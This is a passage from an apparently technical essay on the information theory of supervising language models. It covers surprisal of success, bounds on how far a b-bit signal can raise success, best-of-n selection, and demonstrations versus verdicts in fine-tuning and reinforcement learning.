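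The surprisal of success depends heavily on the student. Suppose, for illustration, that the student considers all valid proofs equally likely, which implies that there are $2^{1190}$ of them, and that each is 500 tokens long. A machine that picks tokens at random would produce one of them with probability $2^{1190-8300}$, which is a surprisal of about 7,100 bits. Pretraining has reduced this to 10 bits for the student. The original argument was right that a label cannot supply thousands of bits, but this student does not need that many.

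It also explains how a very short message can sometimes replace a long response. Rinberg and colleagues let a small model ask a larger one ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt at a problem. On the competition problems, they compare the 10 bits in the answers with the raw length of the larger model's full response, about 18,000 bits, and get a ratio of 0.0006. But the answers influence which solution the small model writes and do not encode the larger model's response, so the 10 bits should be compared with the surprisal of a correct solution under the small model.

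One can estimate $\alpha$ by sampling the student many times and counting successes, but only if successes are common enough to show up. If 1,000 tries all fail, $\alpha$ is probably below 0.003, which puts the surprisal of success above 8.4 bits but sets no upper limit. Averaging the success rate over many tasks can also understate the surprisal. If a student succeeds half the time on half of its tasks and once in a million tries on the rest, its average success rate is 25%, which corresponds to a surprisal of 2 bits. The average surprisal is about 10.5 bits, and on the hard tasks it is about 20.

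### Restricting the student to the acceptable set

Suppose we could stop the student from ever writing an unacceptable output, and otherwise leave its preferences alone. Its new distribution $q$ would give probability $p(y)/\alpha$ to every acceptable output and zero to everything else. The relative entropy between the new distribution and the old one is

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{y \in A} q(y) \log_2 \frac{q(y)}{p(y)} = \sum_{y \in A} q(y) \log_2 \frac{1}{\alpha} = \log_2 \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

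Every acceptable output becomes $1/\alpha$ times as likely as before, so the logarithm of this ratio is the same for all of them, and its average is $\log_2(1/\alpha)$ bits. The student that succeeds once in 1,000 tries needs about 10 bits to succeed every time.

No other way of making the student always succeed is closer. If $r$ is any distribution that produces only acceptable outputs, then

$$D(r \,\|\, p) = \log_2 \frac{1}{\alpha} + D(r \,\|\, q),$$

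and the last term is never negative. For example, a student that always recites the same memorized proof also succeeds every time, but if that proof had a text surprisal of 1,200 bits, the student has moved 1,200 bits from where it started. Relative entropy measures only how far the student has to move. How much of that distance a supervisor's signal can cover is a separate question.

Yudkowsky proposed a similar measure for intelligence in general. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he finds the fraction of possible outcomes that an agent likes at least as much as the one it achieved, and takes the logarithm of one over that fraction. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restates this as the default probability of doing at least as well, converted to bits, so that reaching the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes takes 2 bits of optimization. If every outcome is either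 acceptable or unacceptable, and the default is the student's own distribution before supervision, an acceptable output scores exactly $\log_2(1/\alpha)$.

The main objection to Yudkowsky's measure is that it depends on the choice of default. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* notes that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and argues that finding the right default distribution is essentially the whole problem. This objection is serious for a universal measure of intelligence but less serious for supervision, where the natural default is a particular model that we can sample. Because the measure still depends on that model, the 10 bits describe only how far this student is from success on this task.

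A comment on Yudkowsky's original essay raises a harder problem. A program can now play checkers provably correctly, so this reasoning seems to imply that playing checkers requires no optimization at all. The problem is more extreme for proofs.

### How a proof can contain almost no information

The algorithmic information in a text, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that prints it and stops. English (2000), in *Optimization Is Easy and Learning Is Hard In the Typical Function*, compares such a program to a self-extracting archive. Most texts have no short program, since fewer than one string in $2^k$ can be compressed by more than $k$ bits. (To measure whole tasks rather than single texts, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, use the shortest program that reaches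 a given score.)

A proof, however, always has a short program. The program goes through all possible texts in order of length, runs each one through a proof checker, and prints the first that proves the statement. It needs the axioms, the statement, the checker and a loop. The checker may be longer than a 500-token proof, but the same checker works for every theorem. For a student that already has the checker and the statement, the loop adds a small, fixed number of bits, even if the proof is a million tokens long. (Printing one particular wording takes more, because the program also needs to know which valid proof to stop at.)

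By this measure, a supervisor who gives the student a complete proof of an open problem conveys almost no information. Shannon's measure gives the same result if the student can compute without limit, because the proof follows from the question. The student cannot create information by searching, either. English proves that a program that searches through a function's values cannot add more algorithmic information than the program itself contains, however long it runs.

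Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, take results like this as a sign that the classical measures leave something out. Mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms without any outside information. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, started with rules and a training method that are simple to describe and ended up with megabytes of chess knowledge in its weights. Yet classical information theory implies that neither process produced much information.

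The classical measures leave out running time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{2500}$ texts of 500 tokens. A computer that checked $10^{18}$ of them per second would need $10^{2482}$ seconds to check them all, and the universe is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old.

### Information for a student with limited computation

Charles Bennett's logical depth is one way to include running time. The depth of a text is roughly the time its shortest program takes to run. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes his example of a table that lists the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century. The table contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner the work of calculating. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) gives another of his examples, the largest prime factor of $2^{136}+1$. That description is very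 short, but computing the number from it takes a lot of work. A random number of the same size has no short description.

Defining a text's depth as the running time of the shortest program that prints it makes depth fragile, because a program one bit longer might run far faster. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) gives Bennett's more careful version, in which a text has depth $d$ with $b$ bits of significance if every program that prints it within time $d$ is at least $b$ bits longer than it needs to be. A hard proof is deep in this sense, since any program that prints it quickly must already contain much of the proof. *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric* (2026) connects depth to the number of steps needed to derive a statement from axioms. The connection holds only if no program can output a statement much faster than someone could write out its derivation, which is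 questionable because a program can print a theorem without proving it.

Depth measures how much work a text saves. It doesn't measure how much a particular student learns from reading it. For that, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, redefine entropy for a receiver that can only use a limited family of predictors, $\mathcal{V}$. The usable entropy of $Y$ given $X$ is the lowest average surprisal that any predictor in the family can achieve:

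$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right].$$

The usable information that $X$ provides about $Y$ is how much this quantity falls when the receiver sees $X$. If the family includes every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

Suppose half of a set of hard mathematical statements are true, and a student can do no better than even odds from the statement alone. For this student, the usable entropy of the truth label is 1 bit per statement, although the ordinary entropy is zero because each statement determines whether it is true. If the supervisor adds a proof or refutation that the student can follow well enough to be 99% sure and right 99% of the time, the usable entropy falls to 0.08 bits. The proof or refutation therefore provides 0.92 bits of usable information about whether the statement is true.

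Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation, so the data-processing inequality does not hold for it. Xu and colleagues use the example of an encrypted message. The encrypted text and the plain text carry the same information for a receiver with unlimited computation, but the encrypted text is nearly useless to anyone else until someone decrypts it. A supervisor can therefore give the student usable information through computation alone.

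Finzi and colleagues divide the information in data into structure that a computationally limited learner can extract and a remainder that will always look random to it. Among programs that run within a time limit, they look for the one that minimizes the sum of its own length and the average surprisal of the data under its predictions. The length of that program is the data's *epiplexity*, which measures the structure, and the remaining surprisal is its *time-bounded entropy*.

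A pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random key into a long string that looks random, shows how much limits on computation can change these numbers. If the generator turns a 256-bit key into a million bits, the ordinary entropy of the output is only 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if the generator is secure, the entropy for a learner limited to practical running times is close to a million bits. But the output has almost no epiplexity, because it contains nothing that such a learner could learn.

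They also trained language models to predict the result of applying a simple rule 48 times to a row of 64 black or white cells. The starting row determines the result, so the result's ordinary entropy given that row is zero. The models learned to predict one rule's results almost immediately and made no progress on another, rule 30. On a third, rule 54, they kept improving slowly, and the epiplexity was high. These rules are all equally short to write down. Knowing that a question determines its answer therefore helps little in judging whether a student can produce that answer, or learn to.

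The surprisal of success already reflects these limits, because $\alpha$ is the success rate of an actual student with limited computation. When the limits change, so does the surprisal. If the student succeeds once in 1,000 tries when it writes the proof immediately, and once in 10 when it first works on scratch paper, the extra thinking has reduced the surprisal of success from 10 bits to 3.3 without any message from outside.

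### Missing computation and missing facts

A small model may be unable to give the first five decimal places of $\sqrt{17}$, but 17 well-chosen yes-or-no questions ("is the first decimal digit below 5?") would always be enough to identify them, because there are only 100,000 possible answers. Rinberg and colleagues, who use this example, argue that no sequence of yes-or-no questions will help, since the model cannot derive the digits. Their argument holds only for questions about the model's own reasoning.

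The small model has 100,000 equally likely possibilities whether it is guessing five digits of $\sqrt{17}$ or five unknown digits of a stranger's phone number. In both cases, the right answer has a surprisal of 16.6 bits, and 17 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it. But a calculator could give the model the digits of $\sqrt{17}$, while no calculation could give it the phone number.

A proof can be worked out from the prompt, like the digits of $\sqrt{17}$, but most plans also depend partly on facts the prompt doesn't give, like the phone number. Suppose a student has to plan how a hospital will move its patient records to a new computer system over one weekend. The plan's success depends on facts about this hospital, such as whether the backup generator works, whether the pharmacy's software can read the new format, and whether the only technician who understands the old system is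 on holiday. Suppose there are ten such independent facts, the prompt leaves each at fifty-fifty, and a plan fails if it gets any of them wrong. The best possible plan then succeeds with probability 1 in 1,024, which corresponds to 10 bits, about the same as the proof.

The student can find the 10 bits for the proof by itself, but not the 10 bits for the hospital plan. With a proof checker, it can write attempts until one passes, which takes about 1,000 attempts on average, or fewer if it thinks longer. For the hospital, it can write out all 1,024 plans, one of which must be right, but it can't work out which one by thinking. Picking the right plan requires knowing the ten facts or trying the plans on the hospital.

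We can separate the two kinds of gap by comparing the student with an ideal reasoner that sees the same prompt and has unlimited computation. If $\alpha^*$ is the best success rate that reasoner could reach, then

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\alpha} = \log_2 \frac{\alpha^*}{\alpha} + \log_2 \frac{1}{\alpha^*}.$$

The first term measures missing computation and the second measures missing facts. For a provable statement, $\alpha^*$ is 1 because the ideal reasoner will eventually find a proof, so the whole gap is missing computation. If the student's hospital plans work once in a million tries, the surprisal of success is about 20 bits. Half of that comes from missing facts, and half from the student's failure to plan well with the facts it has.

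Assuming fifty-fifty odds for each fact is extreme, because the student learns a lot about hospitals in general in pretraining. If it were 95% confident in its guess about each of the ten facts, and that confidence were well calibrated, its best plan would succeed about 60% of the time and only 0.74 bits would be missing. General knowledge reduces the missing information only to the extent that this hospital is typical.

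A student can also plan for uncertainty. The plan "Test the generator on Friday, and postpone if it fails" is sound whether or not the generator works, because the people carrying it out will learn the missing fact. A student that can telephone the hospital can also get information that isn't in the prompt. What counts as a missing fact therefore depends on what the student can look up, and when.

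Programs usually involve both kinds of gap. Checking whether a program sorts a list correctly takes only computation, but checking whether it does what its user had in mind also takes information about the user. Even unlimited analysis of the million lines of code in Burns and colleagues' example could not fully settle whether the code does what the user wanted.

In practice, the two kinds of gap can be hard to tell apart. An encrypted message contains its plain text, so an ideal reasoner could recover it without more information. A student that cannot break the code can no more work out the plain text than a phone number it has never seen. But a key of a few hundred or a few thousand bits could let the student read any number of messages, whereas learning one phone number doesn't help it predict the next.

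## How far a few bits can raise the chance of a correct output

The original argument set the length of a proof against the one bit in a label. If we replace length with the surprisal of success, the argument has four premises:

1. Before supervision, the student produces an acceptable output with probability $\alpha$.
2. The supervisor's signal about the task has at most $b$ bits, meaning that it takes one of at most $2^b$ values.
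3. A signal with $2^b$ possible values multiplies the student's chance of success by at most $2^b$.
4. Supervision on other tasks does nothing for this one, so each task has to pay separately for the bits it needs.

If all four hold, the student's chance of success after supervision is at most $2^b\alpha$. A supervisor that sends one bit per task can at best double the student's chance, which helps little if it starts at one in a million. This bound is a short theorem. The difficulties are in measuring $\alpha$ and in the assumption that bits are counted separately for each task.

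### The bound and its proof

Suppose a student that receives a $b$-bit message succeeds with probability $P$. Now take the supervisor away, and let the student pick one of the $2^b$ possible messages at random and react exactly as if the supervisor had sent it. With probability $2^{-b}$ it picks the message that the supervisor would have sent, and in that case it succeeds as often as the supervised student does. The guessing student therefore succeeds with probability at least $2^{-b}P$. If the student's unaided success rate $\alpha$ is at least as good as guessing a message, then

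$$P \le 2^b \alpha.$$

In symbols, let $\pi_m(A)$ be the probability that the student's output is acceptable after it receives message $m$, and let $P(m)$ be the probability that the supervisor sends $m$ on this task. Then

$$P = \sum_m P(m)\,\pi_m(A) \;\le\; \sum_m \pi_m(A) = 2^b \cdot \frac{1}{2^b}\sum_m \pi_m(A),$$

and the average on the right is the success rate of the guessing student. The supervisor may know everything, and the student's reaction may include any amount of training on the message. The proof also works whether the student lacks facts or computation, since picking a message at random takes neither.

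For example, suppose $\alpha = 2^{-40}$, about one in 1.1 trillion, and the supervisor sends 20 bits. The student then succeeds with probability at most $2^{-20}$, just under one in a million. With 30 bits the limit is one in 1,024, and with 40 bits the bound no longer limits anything. Each bit can at most double the chance of success. The bound almost never limits the effect of long messages. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) puts a written comment of 1,024 tokens at up to 17,600 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for a score from 1 to 10, which can raise the chance of success at most tenfold.

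Versions of this result exist in several fields. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proved one for analysts who test many models on the same held-out data and risk choosing a model that fits those data by luck. If the analyst has a probability of at most $\beta$ of being fooled under any fixed set of test results, and the results can take $2^b$ values, the probability of being fooled is at most $2^b\beta$. The same bound holds for any event, including a student's output being acceptable. The paper also shows that the bound applies to a sequence of messages, with $2^b$ replaced by the number of possible combinations. Ten messages of 2 bits each have at most $2^{20}$ combinations, even if the supervisor chooses each one after seeing what came before.

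Cryptographers use a similar rule for secrets. *Fuzzy Extractors*, a paper on making keys from fingerprints and other noisy data, measures a secret by its min-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the best single guess is right. Side information with at most $2^\lambda$ possible values lowers the average min-entropy by at most $\lambda$. That rule assumes one right answer, but a long output usually has many acceptable versions. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, quotes the "miracle" theorem, which extends the limit to any payoff between 0 and 1. Setting the payoff to 1 for every acceptable output and 0 for the rest gives the bound above.

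### Why average information is the wrong count

The $b$ in the bound is the logarithm of the number of possible messages. The bound fails if we replace $b$ with mutual information, the average we used earlier to measure labels, which can be much smaller. A balanced yes-or-no label with 30% random errors carries 0.119 bits on average, which would let the student's chance of being correct rise by a factor of at most 1.09. But a student that guesses at even odds and then follows the label goes from 50% to 70%, a factor of 1.4. Mestel gives the correct limit on this factor for noisy messages, which is the sum, over all possible messages, of the highest probability with which any state of the truth would produce that message. For this label the sum is $0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4$.

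A message that carries little information on average can greatly raise the chance of a correct output. Suppose the right answer is one of $2^{40}$ equally likely strings, and the supervisor sends it in full one time in 40 and otherwise sends a blank. The message carries exactly 1 bit on average, but the student's chance of success rises from about one in a trillion to about one in 40. Dwork and colleagues give a formula for how much a message with a given average information can raise the chance of success. The example doesn't violate the bound, because this supervisor has $2^{40}+1$ possible messages.

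### What counts as the student's unaided chance

One bit can at most double the best success rate that a student can reach without any message about the right answer, but it can raise the student's habitual rate by much more. Scratch paper raised an earlier student's success rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10, so a supervisor could raise that student's chances a hundredfold with the single bit "use scratch paper". But the student could have used scratch paper without being told. If it had guessed between "use it" and "don't", its success rate would have been at least one in 20, and the bit would at most double that.

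This rate is hard to measure because training can raise it without conveying anything about which answers are correct. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo-2, an openly available language model with 7 billion parameters, on arithmetic problems with randomly assigned rewards. They started from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from early in the stage of training that follows general pretraining. It answered 13.5% of new problems correctly. After training on its own answers, it averaged about 27% over 16 runs. A calculation with $\alpha = 0.135$ would attribute that increase to supervision, although the rewards contained no information about the answers.

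When the same checkpoint was trained on answers from a slightly earlier checkpoint, again with random rewards, one of the 16 runs reached 80% accuracy. The average gain over the 16 runs was only 4.5 percentage points, so the other 15 gained less than half a point each on average. Someone who keeps the 80% run has chosen it from 16 by measuring accuracy, and that choice carries up to 4 bits of information. The prompts may also have contributed. In a related experiment that replaced the questions with random tokens, the best run reached 68.5% when the prompt still included an instruction to solve a math problem, but no run exceeded 23% without it.

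### Digit questions and whole guesses

Suppose the answer to a task is a string of 40 binary digits, and the student considers all $2^{40}$ strings equally likely. If the supervisor knows the answer and will say whether each digit is a 1, the student needs 40 questions. If the supervisor will only accept or reject complete guesses, the student needs about $2^{39}$, or 550 billion, guesses on average. A person checking one guess per minute nonstop would need about a million years.

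Both supervisors answer yes or no, and the student stops at the first "yes", so 40 verdicts can produce only 41 different records: "yes" on one of the 40 guesses, or "no" on all of them. Mestel proves that, when the inputs fully determine a system's replies, the number of distinct records limits the gain. Forty verdicts are therefore equivalent to $\log_2 41 \approx 5.4$ bits, not 40, and a million verdicts to about 20.

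| Supervision on a 40-digit binary answer | Possible records | Highest chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 in 1.1 trillion |
| 40 verdicts on whole guesses | 41 | 1 in 27 billion |
| 1 million verdicts on whole guesses | 1,000,001 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 20 answers to digit questions | about 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 40 answers to digit questions | $2^{40}$ | certain |

*Verification with Transfer* (Yueksel, 2026), a preprint whose proofs are almost entirely checked in Lean, gives the general rule. After $n$ verdicts on whole answers, a student succeeds with probability at most the combined prior probability of $n+1$ answers, the $n$ it tested and one more it can submit untested if all $n$ are rejected. If all $k$-bit answers are equally likely, the student therefore needs $2^k - 1$ verdicts to be certain of succeeding.

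The student can also combine the two kinds of question. If it learns 30 of the 40 digits, 1,024 candidates remain, and 1,023 verdicts are enough to determine the other 10. Each well-chosen digit halves the number of verdicts needed. But a supervisor can answer digit questions only if it already has an answer, while it can give a verdict as long as it can recognise a good one.

### Picking the best of several outputs

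In practice, people often use verdicts by having a model write $n$ outputs and keeping the best. If the student's tries are independent and the supervisor always recognises an acceptable output, the chance that at least one is acceptable is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^n \le n\alpha.$$

The supervisor's choice is a message with $n$ possible values, so the same bound applies with $b = \log_2 n$. For a student that succeeds once in 1,000 tries, the best of 100 outputs is acceptable 9.5% of the time, close to the limit of 10%. The best of 1,000 is acceptable 63% of the time, and the best of 5,000 more than 99%.

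Best-of-$n$ selection also limits how far outputs can drift from what the student would normally write, because no output becomes more than $n$ times as likely as before. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the new probability of each output when a score ranks all outputs without ties. If a single try scores no higher than $y$ with probability $F$, and strictly lower with probability $F^-$, then the best of $n$ tries is $y$ with probability $F^n - (F^-)^n$. This is at most $n(F - F^-)$, where $F - F^-$ is the student's original probability of writing $y$.

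Many papers calculate the relative entropy between the new distribution and the old one as $\log_2 n - 1.44\,(n-1)/n$ bits, which is about 8.5 bits for $n = 1{,}000$. Beirami and colleagues also prove that this formula is an upper limit and show that the true value can be much lower. If a model has only two outputs, equally likely, and one is better, the relative entropy after selection is at most 1 bit, however large $n$ is. This matches the earlier calculation for a student restricted to acceptable outputs, since $\log_2(1/\alpha)$ is 1 bit when $\alpha$ is one half.

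Selecting the best of several outputs can look more successful than it is. The best of $n$ outputs beats a single ordinary output with probability at most $n/(n+1)$, which is 99.9% for $n = 1{,}000$. A supervisor who compares outputs may therefore see an improvement almost every time. But if an ordinary output is acceptable with probability $\alpha = 2^{-40}$, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 is acceptable is less than one in a billion.

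### Can 50 bits unlock a million?

Researchers who study optimization have debated a conjecture similar to the bound, that observing $b$ more bits about its environment lets an agent exert at most $b$ more bits of optimization on it. Here an agent exerts $m$ bits of optimization if it can reliably bring about whichever of $2^m$ outcomes it chooses. Suppose a lamp's switch is wired in one of two ways, with equal probability. An agent that doesn't know the wiring can't control whether the lamp ends up on. One bit about the wiring gives it full control over the lamp, which is one bit of optimization.

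The conjecture is false, however. Suppose a channel transmits a million bits, but only for a sender who enters the right 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess gets through with probability $2^{-50}$ and transmits about a billionth of a bit on average, while one who knows the password transmits a million bits. Even a single bit can have a large effect. Suppose the channel instead carries a 1,001-digit binary number, but only if its last digit matches a hidden bit. A sender who knows the hidden bit can transmit 1,000 bits every time, and one who doesn't gets through about half the time, so learning that bit adds about 500 bits on average.

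A password does so much only because somebody had already built the channel and its lock. A bank password can move a fortune only if there is a bank and the account has money in it, and the thief also needs to know how banking works. These requirements don't rescue the conjecture. We can model the world as a string of bits that changes by fixed, reversible rules, and count everything the agent must know about those rules. Written out in full, this knowledge is longer than the string the agent gains control of. But the rules can be very regular, as physical laws are, and then a short description is enough.

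The password example fits the bound on success. Suppose a student has memorised a million-bit program but writes it only after seeing a particular 50-bit codeword. Without being shown the codeword, the student can guess it and succeed with probability $2^{-50}$. Seeing the codeword raises that probability to 1, an increase by a factor of $2^{50}$, which is the most that 50 bits allow. In the hidden-bit example, the sender's chance of getting the number through doubles, which is the most that one bit allows. The conjecture failed because it measured the size of what gets through, and the sender already had those million bits.

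Yudkowsky's measure, which uses the probability of doing at least as well by default, avoids the problem. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he imagines a single switch, set at random, that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. By his measure, forcing the switch into the right position takes only one bit of optimization. So the slogan "one bit in, one bit out" holds only if "out" refers to the surprisal of success, not to the length or importance of the output. A one-bit label can lead a student to write a very long, correct proof, provided the student had about an even chance of writing one unaided.

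### When tasks share a rule

The weakest part of the argument is the premise that each task needs its own bits of supervision. Suppose someone has encrypted 1,000 messages with the same 20-bit key, and the student has to decipher all of them. For each message, the student's chance of success is about $2^{-20}$. The supervisor can send the key once, which takes 20 bits in total, or 0.02 bits per message, instead of the 20,000 bits it would need if it had to supervise each message separately.

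This doesn't violate the bound if we apply it to all the tasks together. Let $\alpha_{\text{all}}$ be the student's unaided chance of getting every task right. Then the supervisor must send at least

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\alpha_{\text{all}}}$$

bits before the student can be certain of getting every task right. If the tasks have nothing in common, the student's chances multiply and the bits add up to 20,000. If they all depend on one key, a single lucky guess solves everything, so $\alpha_{\text{all}}$ is still $2^{-20}$. Most collections of real tasks are somewhere in between.

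Proofs share methods in the same way. The proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 used the number $4p_1\cdots p_k - 1$. A student that learns this trick can also prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 5 when divided by 6, by using $6p_1\cdots p_k - 1$, with no further supervision. But the trick doesn't carry over to primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. The obvious variant is $4p_1\cdots p_k + 1$, but with 5 as the only prime on the list this gives 21, whose prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave remainder 3. The student has to get a different idea for that proof from somewhere else.

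Related tasks can also let a student learn an answer one bit at a time from verdicts on whole answers. In Yueksel's model, a hidden string of bits determines the answers to all tasks. The main task asks for $k$ bits at once, and a verdict on it covers all $k$. Each related task has a one-bit answer, so a single verdict on the guess "0" reveals it. If each of these answers supplies a new bit of the main answer, the student needs $k$ verdicts on easy tasks instead of $2^k - 1$ on the hard one. For a 40-bit answer, that is 40 verdicts instead of about a trillion. When related tasks also depend on hidden bits that are irrelevant to the main task, the student needs extra verdicts to separate these out.

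Yueksel proves that a curriculum, which sets all the easy tasks first, does as well as any other plan under a fixed limit on the number of tasks and verdicts, provided that the verdicts are always correct and the easy tasks don't depend on them. If the supervisor makes mistakes, alternating between easy tasks and the main task can be far better. In one small example, where verdicts are wrong 1% of the time and the easy tasks also miss 1% of positive answers, alternating gives a wrong answer once in 10,000 tries, while the best plan that sets all the easy tasks first gives one about once in 200.

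These results concern an ideal learner, and real learners can fail to use all the information they receive. Yueksel trained small neural networks from scratch on problems of this kind and compared their success with that of a perfect reasoner given the same information. The networks used essentially all the information they received when the hidden string was 5 bits long, 49% at 7 bits, 14% at 8 bits and none at 11. They had about 400,000 parameters, and some recovered more information with longer training, so the percentages don't apply to pretrained language models.

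Experiments with larger systems also suggest that students can reuse what they learn from short signals. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) tested AI research agents that search for good ways to model a dataset. Some agents saw a numerical score for each attempt, and others learned only whether the attempt had improved on earlier ones. On all eight datasets, the agents with one-bit feedback matched or slightly outperformed the others on unseen data. A modelling strategy applies to every case in the dataset, so each bit about the strategy affects all of those cases. One-bit feedback may have been enough because the strategies differed greatly in quality, and it might do worse when the differences are small.

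How much a student can reuse supervision across problems depends on more than its current success rate. Mao and colleagues compared two OLMo checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of arithmetic problems. After the same training with rewards for correct answers, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. The second checkpoint was then about 16 times as likely as before to solve problems on which it had received no supervision. If each problem needed its own supervision, the checkpoint's success rate on the unsupervised problems could not have changed.

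The per-task bound still holds for whatever a task does not share with others. The student that planned the hospital's move was about 20 bits short, 10 for facts about the hospital and 10 for poor planning. Suppose the student has to write such plans for 1,000 hospitals, and it plans poorly because it lacks one general rule that takes 10 bits to identify. Feedback on the first few hospitals can supply that rule for all of them, so the total is 10,010 bits instead of 20,000. The other 10,000 bits are facts such as whether a particular backup generator works, and feedback on one hospital does not reveal them for another.

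## Demonstrations, verdicts and comments on parts

A supervisor who wants better proofs from a student can write a proof for the student to learn from, accept or reject the proofs the student writes, or comment on particular steps. A message with $2^b$ possible values can raise the chance of success at most $2^b$-fold, but most messages raise it far less. To compare the three kinds of supervision, we need the average number of bits each carries about which outputs are acceptable.

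### One demonstration and one verdict

Suppose the student is unsure which of many possible sets contains the acceptable outputs, and each set has total probability $\alpha$ under the student's output distribution $p$. The supervisor knows the true set $A$ and demonstrates one output from it. The supervisor has the same relative preferences as the student, so it picks each $y$ in $A$ with probability $q_A(y) = p(y)/\alpha$.

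The calculation also needs a symmetry assumption: in the student's view, every output it might write has the same chance, $\alpha$, of being acceptable. This is true of a student that writes only the outputs it considers most likely to pass, because those outputs are tied. The student then expects to see $y$ as the demonstration with probability

$$\Pr(y \in A)\cdot \frac{p(y)}{\alpha} = p(y).$$

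The information that the demonstration $Y$ carries about $A$ is the average relative entropy between the supervisor's distribution and the one the student expected. For every possible $A$, this is the same distance as for a student restricted to acceptable outputs:

$$I(Y;A) = D(q_A \,\|\, p) = \log_2 \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

A demonstration therefore carries exactly the surprisal of success. Without the symmetry it carries less. For example, a student that is already certain that one of its usual proofs is valid learns nothing about validity from seeing that proof. (A supervisor that used its choice of wording as a code could convey more.)

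For a verdict, the student writes an output and the supervisor says whether it belongs to $A$. Once the output is on the page, only $A$ can affect the answer, so the information in the verdict $V$ is its entropy:

$$I(V;A \mid Y) = H(\alpha) = \alpha \log_2 \frac{1}{\alpha} + (1-\alpha)\log_2\frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

| Prior success rate $\alpha$ | One demonstration | One verdict | Average tries per success |
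|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 bits | 0.47 bits | 10 |
| 0.001 | 10 bits | 0.011 bits | 1,000 |

A verdict carries the most information when $\alpha$ is one half, because the student is then least able to predict it. At $\alpha = 0.001$, the verdict is nearly always the "no" that the student expected, and verdicts are similarly uninformative when the student nearly always succeeds. Above one half, a verdict carries more information than a demonstration. At $\alpha = 0.9$, a verdict carries 0.47 bits and a demonstration 0.15 bits, since the demonstration usually resembles what the student would have written anyway, while a "no" identifies one of its remaining mistakes.

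Neither formula includes the length of the output. In the earlier example of a proof with a text surprisal of 1,200 bits, only about 10 bits concern which proofs are valid. The rest come from the supervisor's notation, order of steps and phrasing. Ordinary training on the demonstration pushes the student to reproduce all 1,200 bits.

When success is rare, supervisor mistakes reduce the information in verdicts far more than in demonstrations. Suppose $\alpha = 0.001$ and 70% of the supervisor's demonstrations are valid, with the invalid ones resembling the student's own failures. Each demonstration then carries 6.1 bits instead of 10. If the supervisor instead gives verdicts and flips 30% of them at random, each carries about 0.0005 bits instead of 0.011. It would accept about 300 of every 1,000 proofs, of which fewer than one on average would be valid. To provide these demonstrations, though,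 the supervisor must write a valid proof 70% of the time on a task where the student almost never can, which a weak supervisor of a strong student will rarely manage.

### Sampling and filtering

If nobody can write a demonstration, the student can write many attempts and the supervisor can keep the ones that pass. When a fraction $\alpha = 0.001$ of attempts pass, it takes about 1,000 tries, and so 1,000 verdicts, to get the 10 bits in one demonstration. That is 0.010 bits per try, slightly less than the 0.011 bits in a verdict, because filtering discards the information in the rejections. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it discards half the information. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that training with pass-or-fail rewards also takes on the order of $1/\alpha$ attempts to reliably estimate even one component of the change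 to the model's weights.

*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post on supervised and reinforcement learning, reports an experiment in which a small neural network had to memorize a random number between 1 and $N$. When training showed it the number, it needed 2 attempts at every $N$ tested. When it learned only whether its guess was right, it needed 19, 129 and 599 attempts for $N$ of 10, 100 and 500. Blind guessing takes $N$ attempts on average, so the network did worse than random search, although the post calls it slightly better. For $N = 100$, a demonstration carries 6.6 bits and a verdict on the first guess carries 0.081, a ratio of 82. The measured ratio of attempts was about 65. Counting each verdict as a full bit would have predicted a ratio below 7.

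*A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the same pattern in terms of how much computation is available relative to the difficulty of the task. With far too little computation, successes almost vanish and the number of attempts needed grows without limit. With ample computation, learning continues, but each round of training adds less.

These figures would suggest that fine-tuning on a model's own successes is a slightly wasteful version of learning from verdicts. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* makes the stronger claim that such fine-tuning does worse in practice, because it rewards the model for predicting every token of a successful attempt when most of them had little to do with the success. The essay cites no measurements, but Song and colleagues provide some evidence. A version of their method that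 imitated only the accepted answers did worse than versions that also learned from the rejected ones.

### One bit per episode

In 2025 researchers argued publicly about how much a model can learn from one episode of reinforcement learning, meaning one complete attempt at a task. The argument began with Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, which found that changing a very small number of parameters was enough for this kind of training. The paper attributed this to reinforcement learning providing roughly one bit per episode, whereas supervised learning arguably provides a number of bits proportional to the number of tokens. Its training run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, for an estimated total of 320,000 bits.

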